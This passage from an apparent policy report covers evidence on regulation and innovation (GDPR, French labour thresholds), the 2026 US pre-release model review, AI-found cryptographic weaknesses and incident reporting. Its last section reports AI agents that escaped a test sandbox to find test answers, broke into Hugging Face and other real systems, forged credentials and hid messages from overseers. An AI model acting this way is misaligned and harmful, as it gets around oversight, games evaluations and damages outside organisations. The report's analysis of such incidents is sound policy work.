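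Something else could still have favoured American data companies at the same time. In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the research, Martin and von Grafenstein note that American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, while Europe's stagnated. They use this to question a different study that blamed the GDPR for slower growth in European firms' use of cloud computing, but the difference in AI investment could also explain part of the gap in venture capital.

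### What kind of invention the GDPR discouraged

Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find modest effects at most, and their working title was "Much Ado about Little?". But they concluded that the GDPR was having a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe, even after rejecting several prominent studies, including the one on disappearing apps.

Their evidence includes annual surveys by Bitkom, a German industry association. Each year since 2020, between 56% and 100% of responding companies have said that the GDPR made innovation projects fail or stopped them from starting. Companies have an interest in complaining about regulation, and the answers do not show how valuable the projects were. The research institute ZEW got milder answers in 2019, when 35% of German firms said the law had complicated innovation, fewer than 5% said it had helped, and 40% saw no effect.

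Econometric work on the ZEW data found no drop in total innovation up to 2020, but a change in its type. Sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales from products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Some of the products counted as new to the firm may have been old products that firms had changed to comply with the law.

The GDPR also influenced what companies invented, as its defenders had hoped. After 2017, European companies filed 1.6% more patents for AI methods that need little data and 1.5% fewer for methods that need a lot. However, they filed 1.1% fewer AI patents overall. The law created a market for software that tracks personal data and documents compliance, but American firms came to dominate it.

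In the most favourable result, large American financial companies with more business in Europe, and so more exposure to the GDPR, later invested more in AI and got more profitable innovations from it. A plausible explanation is that the law forced them to organise their data, which they also needed to do to use AI well. But the sample included only 11 companies, all of them rich and free to use their data under looser rules at home.

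There is even less evidence that the GDPR raised trust. Martin and von Grafenstein know of only one empirical study of the question, and it found no positive effect. In two interview studies, people said they valued having their data stored in Europe, but nobody has shown that this made them more willing to try new products.

### French firms with 49 employees

A study of French labour law offers a clearer comparison than any of the work on the GDPR. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, create a health and safety committee and take on other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen looked for firms that avoided growing to that size. They found unusually many firms just below the threshold, and the share of firms that innovated dropped sharply there.

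Firms that stay small might be less inventive for other reasons, so Aghion and colleagues also examined how firms responded when growth in foreign markets raised demand for their exports. Larger markets usually lead firms to innovate more. But firms with just under 50 employees responded much less than others, which suggests that they were passing up opportunities in order to avoid the new duties.

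The main estimate is that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. This figure comes from a model fitted to the data, in which the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits, so it depends on the model as well as on what happened near the threshold. The estimate of lost welfare counts only consumption, so it leaves out the benefits the rules are meant to provide, which are safer workplaces and a say for employees in how their firm is run.

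The losses were confined to minor patents, the reverse of the pattern under the GDPR. A firm with 49 employees will not accept a large new burden for a small improvement, but it may for a breakthrough that lets it grow far beyond 50. The GDPR, by contrast, restricts the use of personal data in new products and leaves firms unsure what the law allows. That uncertainty is worst for products that nobody has tried before.

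### From millions of firms to a few developers

These results carry over poorly to transparency duties for frontier developers. The GDPR covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data in Europe, including one-person app makers, and the studies repeatedly find that it hurt small and young firms most. The main duties in California, New York and Illinois start at $500 million in revenue. The GDPR also limits what a firm can do with data, while the American laws mostly require disclosure.

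The French study is more relevant because those laws also have thresholds. A developer with revenue of $490 million could in theory limit its growth to stay exempt. Whether it would depends on how much compliance costs.

Few estimates have been published, and the best available comes from the reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The rule would have taken each company about 330 hours a year if it covered 15 companies. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $66,000 a year. The table compares this cost with the revenue threshold in the state laws and with the $100 million threshold for a model's computing costs in California's failed 2024 bill. The second row uses a cost a hundred times higher, in case the estimate is too low.

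| Annual cost of compliance | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|
| $66,000 | 0.013% | 0.07% |
| $6.6 million | 1.3% | 6.6% |

The cost of the state laws probably lies between the two rows. A safety framework takes more work than a quarterly report, but the largest developers were already writing such frameworks. No sensible company would give up much growth to save $66,000. At $6.6 million, some companies just below the threshold might hesitate to grow past it, but a developer with $10 billion in revenue would barely notice the cost.

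Delaying a model's release would cost a developer far more than paperwork. Larkspur, the invented developer with $3 billion in revenue, might expect a new model to raise its revenue by 20%, or $50 million a month. A one-month delay would then cost over 700 times the paperwork estimate. Rules that delay releases therefore need much stronger justification than paperwork requirements. California's law imposes no waiting period.

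Small firms could still be affected indirectly, because they build on large developers' models. Jia and colleagues describe a similar dependence under the GDPR. Many start-ups planned to follow the big platforms' approach to compliance, but the platforms announced their plans only around the date the law took effect, and some changed them later. A frontier developer that altered its terms at the last minute could put its customers in the same position. This is a reason to give developers clear rules well in advance, even if they can easily afford the paperwork.

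The GDPR is most useful for AI policy as a warning about unclear rules. It sets out principles and leaves firms to work out what these mean in each case. Martin and von Grafenstein find that this led to paralysis more often than to the flexibility it offers in theory. Six years after the law took effect, almost 80% of German companies had not fully implemented it. One medical research group reported spending more time on compliance than on research.

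The GDPR provided for codes of conduct and certification to reduce this uncertainty, but data protection authorities made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone uses them. The EU's AI Act also relies on broad principles, so its Code of Practice has to reduce uncertainty in a way the GDPR's codes did not. Most leading developers had signed the Code by the time their duties under the Act began, which is at least a better start.

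### Products that reached Europe late

Critics of European regulation often point to AI products that Europeans got late or not at all. In the best-known cases from 2023 and 2024, the companies or regulators blamed laws other than the AI Act:

| Product | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked access in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | GDPR; an order from the Italian data protection authority |
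| Google's Bard | Launched in the United States in March 2023 and in the EU in July | GDPR; questions from the Irish regulator |
| Meta AI | Meta paused its European launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | GDPR; the Irish regulator's objection to training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached European iPhones about five months after American ones | Digital Markets Act, which makes large platforms open their systems to rivals |

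In 2024, Meta also withheld an image-capable model from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they could not have caused any of these delays.

The delays are a real drawback, but a company's stated reason for one is not neutral evidence. Apple was fighting the Digital Markets Act at the time, and a missing feature helped it make its case to European customers. Launches were held up because a privacy regulator objected to how a company used personal data, or because a competition law might have forced a company to share access to its system. A duty to publish test results does not restrict the use of personal data or require a company to share access. The AI Act requires more than disclosure, so it could also cause delays now that enforcement has begun.

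### The argument from China

Thierer's warning about China holds only if America's lead is small enough for regulation to matter, and the lead is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

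A rule that delayed every American release by three months could therefore eliminate the lead in publicly available models, at least temporarily. Quarterly reports and published safety frameworks would not have a comparable effect. American developers also have stronger unreleased models, so a later release date does not necessarily mean slower research.

China regulates its own developers too. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. These rules mainly control what people can read, and they exempt models that companies don't offer to the public. Chinese developers might have been closer to the frontier without the rules, but they still came within three months of it while facing pre-release checks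 that California does not impose. Modest reporting duties are therefore unlikely to determine which country leads in AI.

The argument about competition with China is stronger for open models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, from July 2026, argues that fear of open-source AI is causing the United States to lose ground to China. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model was about six months behind the closed frontier and three months behind the best Chinese open model. A law that discouraged American companies from publishing weights, as critics said California's 2024 bill would, could leave American open models further behind. The state laws that passed do not forbid publication or require developers to be able to shut down copies of their models.

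*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries can compete without sacrificing safety. It cites the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovations worth more than the cost of compliance. It also cites a game-theoretic model of five jurisdictions, in which minimal regulation never gave consumers the best result and strict regulation became optimal when foreign competition was strong. The GDPR is a poor example of the Porter hypothesis, because the European innovations it prompted did not make up for those it discouraged. A game-theoretic model can show that a result is possible, but not that American developers would behave as the model predicts.

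### Research on AI rules

Research on AI regulation itself gives some reason to think that rules aimed at developers are beneficial. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical work, finds that existing and expected regulation helps employees persuade their companies to invest in responsible AI. When ethical arguments fail, staff can point to legal risk, especially in companies with established compliance departments. This suggests that rules change what companies spend, but it doesn't show whether the spending makes AI safer.

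*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and the firms that build on it. If a regulator makes the provider invest more in safety, the other firms need to invest less, so a rule aimed at a large developer can reduce the burden on its smaller customers. But an overly strict requirement can drive the provider out of the market, leaving those customers without a model to build on. The paper does not estimate how strict a real rule would have to be to do this.

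None of this research measures the effect of a frontier transparency law. California's has been in force for less than a year and covers very few companies. Researchers could borrow the French method and look for models trained with just under 10²⁶ operations, as a sign that developers were avoiding the law. But a model can fall below the threshold for other reasons. Most of the 2026 Claude models did, yet Anthropic wanted the threshold lowered, which suggests it was not trying to escape the rules. Researchers would also need developers' computing figures, which the transparency laws have so far not produced.

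## Claude Mythos and the American review of models before release

In June 2026 the US government used its legal powers to take a frontier model off the market for the first time, ten days after President Trump signed an order that described the review of new models as voluntary. His administration had repealed Biden's reporting requirement and promised developers less regulation, but it changed its approach after Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos.

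### What officials learned in April

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that Mythos was adept at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into software, and restricted its release. Anthropic wrote in the July post *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* that it had shown at the launch how the model could find and exploit these flaws on its own. Such a model can help companies repair their software or help criminals break into it. The restriction gave defenders a head start that would last until somebody stole the model or another developer matched it.

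No federal law required Anthropic to warn anyone about Claude Mythos or hold it back, so a less careful developer could have put the same model on sale without notice.

Officials had some means of checking Anthropic's claims, because CAISI and UK AISI both had testing agreements with the company. UK AISI published findings on Mythos Preview, the first version. It had recorded rapid progress in attack simulations since December 2025, which made Anthropic's warning hard to dismiss as marketing.

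The EU's AI Office could have asked for access too, but it could not require it until 2 August. Governments with no access agreement and no law requiring access had to rely on what Anthropic and the British institute published.

### From 90 days to 30

After the announcement, the White House drafted an executive order with a 90-day window for reviewing new models. Trump withdrew the draft on 21 May, and the version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. According to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, he withdrew the draft amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive.

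Those concerns had some basis. A 90-day wait before every American release could use up the whole three-month lead over the best Chinese open model, while a 30-day wait would use up a third of it. Larkspur, the invented developer that expects a new model to bring in $50 million a month, would lose about $150 million from a 90-day wait and $50 million from a 30-day wait.

These figures are upper limits, because a review can overlap with the developer's own tests. If a company tests a model for four weeks and gives officials access on the first day, a 30-day review would delay the release by only about two days.

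The shorter window of a month is enough for one careful round of testing of the kind UK AISI runs, but it leaves little time for the developer to fix the problems testers find and for the testers to check the fixes.

### How the review works on paper

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

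1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own secret networks. Its director consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director, but makes the decision.
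3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
4. The developer can then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days, on terms that cover confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days run until the developer releases the model to the trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have it before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

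The order avoids the main weakness of the state laws because it measures what a model can do, so a model below their compute threshold can still qualify. But its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, because the benchmark is secret. The criteria also do not go through the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard. The firm adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency.

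According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review could also miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time is too short. The service also warns that storing sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for thieves. The order provides no new money for the tests.

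Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to the section itself, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. A third prevents companies from suing to enforce the order. Developers therefore had a promise that the order itself would not be used to require licences, but the government might still intervene under other laws.

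### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June the Commerce Department placed Mythos and its public version, Fable, under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception*, Anthropic reported that it had no realistic way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, including for American customers.

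The administration feared that foreign adversaries would use Fable to attack American companies and infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the immediate cause of the decision was apparently a report from Amazon that someone could jailbreak the model. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold.

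A jailbreak alone cannot be the standard for blocking a release, because UK AISI had jailbroken every system it examined, and such a rule would have kept all of them off the market. A workable rule would have to consider how hard the jailbreak is and how much damage the model could do without its safeguards. The government may have weighed both in June, but it published no such rule.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, quotes the company's explanation: "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The administration cleared a broad launch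 on 8 July.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What happened | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted release | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Claude Mythos and Claude Fable | Withdrawal worldwide | Anthropic, after the Commerce Department imposed export controls |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | Limited preview instead of a general release | OpenAI, at the government's request |
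| 8 July | GPT-5.6 | Clearance for a general release | The administration |
| 1 September | Astra | Plan for a broad release, with the strongest cyber capabilities limited to trusted testers at first | OpenAI |

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's plan shows that a developer can restrict the dangerous part of a model without holding back the rest, which inconveniences ordinary users much less than a delay.

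The table is probably incomplete. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew.

### Did the government treat the companies alike?

Anthropic lost two models that customers were already using, while OpenAI got a request before its launch and approval 12 days later. This difference may be justified, since Fable was already on sale when officials learned of the jailbreak and GPT-5.6 was not. A request before release also does less damage because nobody has built a product on the model yet.

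But the administration was also in a separate fight with Anthropic. The Defense Department had been trying since February to have the company designated a "supply chain risk", and the two sides were in court. Transformer wrote that this history made it hard to tell whether the government was acting on a safety concern or trying to hurt a company it disliked. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from the restriction on OpenAI that Anthropic was not a special case. The restriction suggests that the policy was general but doesn't show that the government applied it evenly, which outsiders can't check without knowing the criteria.

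The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that even the administration did not seem to know what safety standards would satisfy it. If so, developers cannot prepare for approval. Firms also struggled with the GDPR's unclear rules, but they had a written text to work from.

### A framework nobody has published

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later an official told reporters that the framework was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Officials invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review a draft at a meeting.

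Most open-source developers did not get that preview. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right demanded publication of the rules, and Stan argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that secrecy favoured the large companies that had read them. This seems right, because a big developer can ask the officials it already meets what they want, while a newcomer doesn't know what to ask. Developers that publish their models' weights most need to know the rules before release, because they cannot recall the copies if the government objects afterwards.

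The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it remained secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to Britain because UK AISI depends on developers' consent, and an American company might refuse if its own government objected.

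### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system "voluntary" in name only. It concedes that no single step created a licence. But the government sets a secret standard, helps decide who gets a model early, has forced one company to withdraw its models and has told another when it could launch. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation predicted this result when Trump signed the order.

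The review differs legally from a licensing system, which would make it an offence to release a model without approval. An American developer can still decline the review and release its model, and the government would then need some other power to stop it. After 12 June, though, every developer knew that the government had found such a power and used it within days. A company that expects the same treatment will wait for approval, whatever the order calls the process. Ropes & Gray had warned of a milder effect, in which a voluntary scheme becomes a standard that companies feel obliged to meet because their competitors do.

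The think tank worries more about abuse. A president could approve a model from a company in which his family had invested and hold back a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank is a political opponent of the administration. Its analysis is also not independent of the October article on open questions, because Adam Conner wrote both. But secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect, and the objection would apply to any president. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that governments may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He wants Congress to require disclosure and to let companies challenge a restriction in court.

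Supporters of the administration's approach can point to its speed. The White House had a review process about four months after Anthropic's warning, while the EU began enforcement 44 months after ChatGPT's release. A statute could hardly have been ready in time for the models that followed Mythos.

They can also defend some of the secrecy. Attackers would learn from a published benchmark which abilities the NSA fears most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. VandeHei adds that only the NSA has the staff and technical skill to test the best models in this field, and that much of what it knows is classified. He says the arrangement is "like a secret regulatory regime" but calls the government's handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking".

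This justifies keeping the tests secret, but not the procedure around them. The government could publish which abilities it tests, how long a review may last, who chooses the trusted partners and what a developer can do about a refusal. It could also publish how many models it has reviewed, delayed and rejected. None of this would help an attacker, and it would let Congress judge whether the reviews did enough good to justify the delays.

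### Weaknesses in encryption

In the second half of 2026, developers began reporting a different kind of capability. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, and a model that is good enough at mathematics may find a faster way to solve them.

At first Anthropic published what its models found. In July it described how researchers using Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, the cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing was nearly ideal. The world was moving to "post-quantum" methods, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, and it was useful to find any faults before everyone depended on them.

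In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

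According to VandeHei, these conversations had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

This is the clearest case so far of developers closing the information gap themselves. They told the government about a capability months before the public heard of it and before they released the models that had it, and the government acted on the information. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of secret government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies supported faster adoption the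 same day. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to convert their own systems by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

### The reported request to stop

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), any further work would go to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause but was unsure whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed such reports, as Barrett wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

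So the public does not know for certain whether its government tried to stop a line of research. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but it cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, who argued against slowing research. The companies would have had little reason to cite that argument if nobody had proposed slowing down.

The case for a pause is that China might steal the work if anyone does it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared this. The fear is reasonable, because a written method for breaking a cipher is far easier to copy than a trained model, and a thief would not need to repeat the research.

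Goldwasser (2026) agrees that researchers should disclose findings carefully, especially when people need time to repair systems, but objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* argues that cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, so less research gives them less reason to trust it. It also argues that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop, a rival may find the same weakness while defenders remain unaware of it.

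Her second point is stronger here, because Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within months of each other. If two companies can find them, a third probably can too. A pause would gain time only if rivals took much longer, and defenders would have to use that time to replace the weak methods. The argument does not depend on who makes it, although Goldwasser and the AI companies all have a stake in the matter. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and they want to continue their research.

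Giving the work to a small team, as the NSA reportedly proposed, would reduce the risk of theft without stopping the research. But fewer people would check the results, and all of them would work closely with one agency.

### Who was left uninformed

Two sets of findings became known that week, and companies handled them in opposite ways. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, one of the main foundations of the new post-quantum methods. It had first shown the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Within days, independent experts concluded that the attack was not practical. Goldwasser explained that it would take a quantum computer with astronomical resources.

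Nobody outside could do the same for the secret findings. The NSA and two other agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but did not identify the systems. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of secret networks to remove several common encryption methods but did not say whether anyone had weakened them, so readers had to guess whether the discoveries affected those methods.

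Many people guessed badly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a plunge in cryptocurrencies, confusion among security experts and rumours that AI was close to solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics. An American official told people they did not have to hoard food. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to change their encryption quickly.

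The organisations that run the affected systems lost the chance to fix them first, as well as their peace of mind. Suppose a hospital has three systems to convert and can manage one a year, and only one of them relies on a weakened method. If the hospital knows which one, it can fix that system in the first year. If it has to choose at random, it will take two years on average. The NSA itself warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, so each year of delay lets them collect another year of patients' records, even if no attack is possible yet.

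Naming the weak methods would also tell attackers where to look, so the government had a reason not to publish everything at once. But outside cryptographers could use the information, and the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government should brief them and let them speak. He also wants NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, to speak for the government on the subject instead of the NSA. NIST (2026) published its own statement only on 3 December, a day after the NSA's.

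The choice of agency matters because the NSA's two jobs, protecting American networks and spying on foreign ones, conflict. An unrepaired weakness can help it spy, and if it hears of one before anyone else, it has the first chance to exploit it. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal such a flaw or keep it for spying, and Soghoian thinks the process is tilted towards secrecy. There is no evidence that the NSA wanted to keep these weaknesses open, and its warning pushed people to replace the old methods.

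Foreign governments depended on what the US government chose to share. Kovacs's *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that British and Australian agencies joined the call, but this does not show whether they had seen the findings or only the warning. California's law would not have ensured that state officials learned of the findings either. A discovery during testing is not a reportable incident under that law, so officials would have learned of it only if the company had included it in a periodic summary of risks from internal use.

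Anthropic's handling of the lattice findings offers a way to tell more people about such discoveries without making them public. A developer could tell the government and a standing group of outside cryptographers at the same time, and that group could include people from NIST and from the firms that maintain widely used encryption software. They could agree on how long to keep the details secret and start repairs in the meantime. The risk of a leak would rise because more people would know, but the NSA would no longer decide alone how serious the problem was and whom to tell.

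## Break-ins by AI models in 2026, incident reporting and outside auditors

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. No American law clearly required the companies to report the break-ins. The Trump administration responded with voluntary promises, a task force and, in December, a deadline for six companies to hire outside auditors.

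### Who noticed, and when

The tests measured how well the models could hack, and the targets should all have been practice systems.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Four, the earliest in January | One | Three, in May |
| Company noticed | 19–20 July | 23–24 July; the January case in August | – | – |
| Told victims | 20 July | From 27 July | – | – |
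| Told the public | 21 July | 30 July; the January case in September | August | September |
| Told a government | Not mentioned in its first announcement | Not mentioned in its first announcement | – | – |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | Anthropic | – | – |

OpenAI was testing its models in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have had no open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models found a way out and looked for the answers to their test. They inferred that the model-hosting platform Hugging Face might have them and broke in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security signals, flagged the intrusion. The company went to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control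 of an AI Model* (2026), and announced the attack on 16 July.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Sources told Reuters that the company was unaware of it until Hugging Face's post, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The sequence in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* suggests that both versions are partly right. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July without knowing that its own models were behind it. Three days later, an alert led it to agents attacking its own network. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two incidents were the same.

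OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three cases within two days, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in a test environment built by a contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open, so they did not need to escape. In the worst case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic could reach only two of the three victims at first, and neither had noticed anything.

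Irregular also ran the tests at Meta and Google, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Meta disclosed its case about a week after Anthropic. Google confirmed its three cases only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. The timeline has no date for when either company noticed its cases or told the victims.

Government testers at UK AISI also reported, on 4 August, that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of their tests, as Anthropic noted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In this case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

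### Slow to notice, quick to disclose

OpenAI publicly disclosed what had happened two days after its alert, and Anthropic did so a week after it began its search. Both would easily have met California's deadline of 15 days from discovery. Most of the delay came before discovery, because Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in.

OpenAI also missed a warning. In late May one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know that the agents had built a message board. The company rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face. If a 15-day reporting deadline had started when the team saw the agent's behavior in May, a report would have been due a month before the break-in.

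An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack.

An OpenAI agent got into an Australian website for Medicare statistics on 18 June. The site held only aggregate data, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. He made the break-in public in September after a phone call with Sam Altman.

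### Whether the law required a report

California's law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the law's definition fits the Hugging Face case poorly. OpenAI lost control of its models, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody stole a model's weights, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

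The remaining category is deception, which is reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. OpenAI's agents hid messages in folder names and forged administrator credentials. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the exception may not apply. A regulator could argue that the agents' behaviour was reportable, but OpenAI would first judge whether the risk had materially increased. The models may also have been below the law's compute threshold. Anthropic's cases are clearer because it found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done.

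Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, conclude that the case probably falls below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. They add that even a reportable incident would have produced little more than a summary. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that under such laws "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, wrote that the version the legislature first passed would have covered the break-in. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

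Data-breach laws generally make the organisation that held the data responsible for warning people, so they don't help when that organisation hasn't noticed the break-in. The European code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches, but the AI Act's exemption for testing before release may cover these cases.

American legislators therefore had to request information by letter. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked the company for a briefing. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, asked for the agents' logs. After OpenAI replied on 31 August, Casar called the answer "insufficient" and complained that the company had not released the logs.

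### What should count as an incident

A duty to report needs a trigger that staff can recognise when it occurs. Deaths and billions of dollars in damage are easy to recognise, but a report made after them comes too late to prevent much. A trigger of "materially increased risk" applies earlier, but the company has to decide whether it has been met when it has most reason to be lenient with itself.

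In its second search, Anthropic scanned 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. When it examined those more closely, it found the four known break-ins and nothing else as serious. A rule that made every sign of internet access reportable would send officials more reports than they could handle, whereas a rule covering only unauthorised access to somebody else's system would have required four reports from Anthropic.

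That narrower trigger would still not have covered what OpenAI's team saw in May, when the agents had reached the internet but not yet broken into Hugging Face. Companies could count such near misses and report the totals every quarter, with a short description of the worst. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask for similar figures on how often a model in internal use exceeded its authorised limits in the past year and how many of those events the company disclosed.

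Incident reporting would slow innovation only slightly. Writing four reports takes little work compared with delaying the most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, as OpenAI did after the break-in. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after finding that agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways.

### Deadlines, and who should get the report

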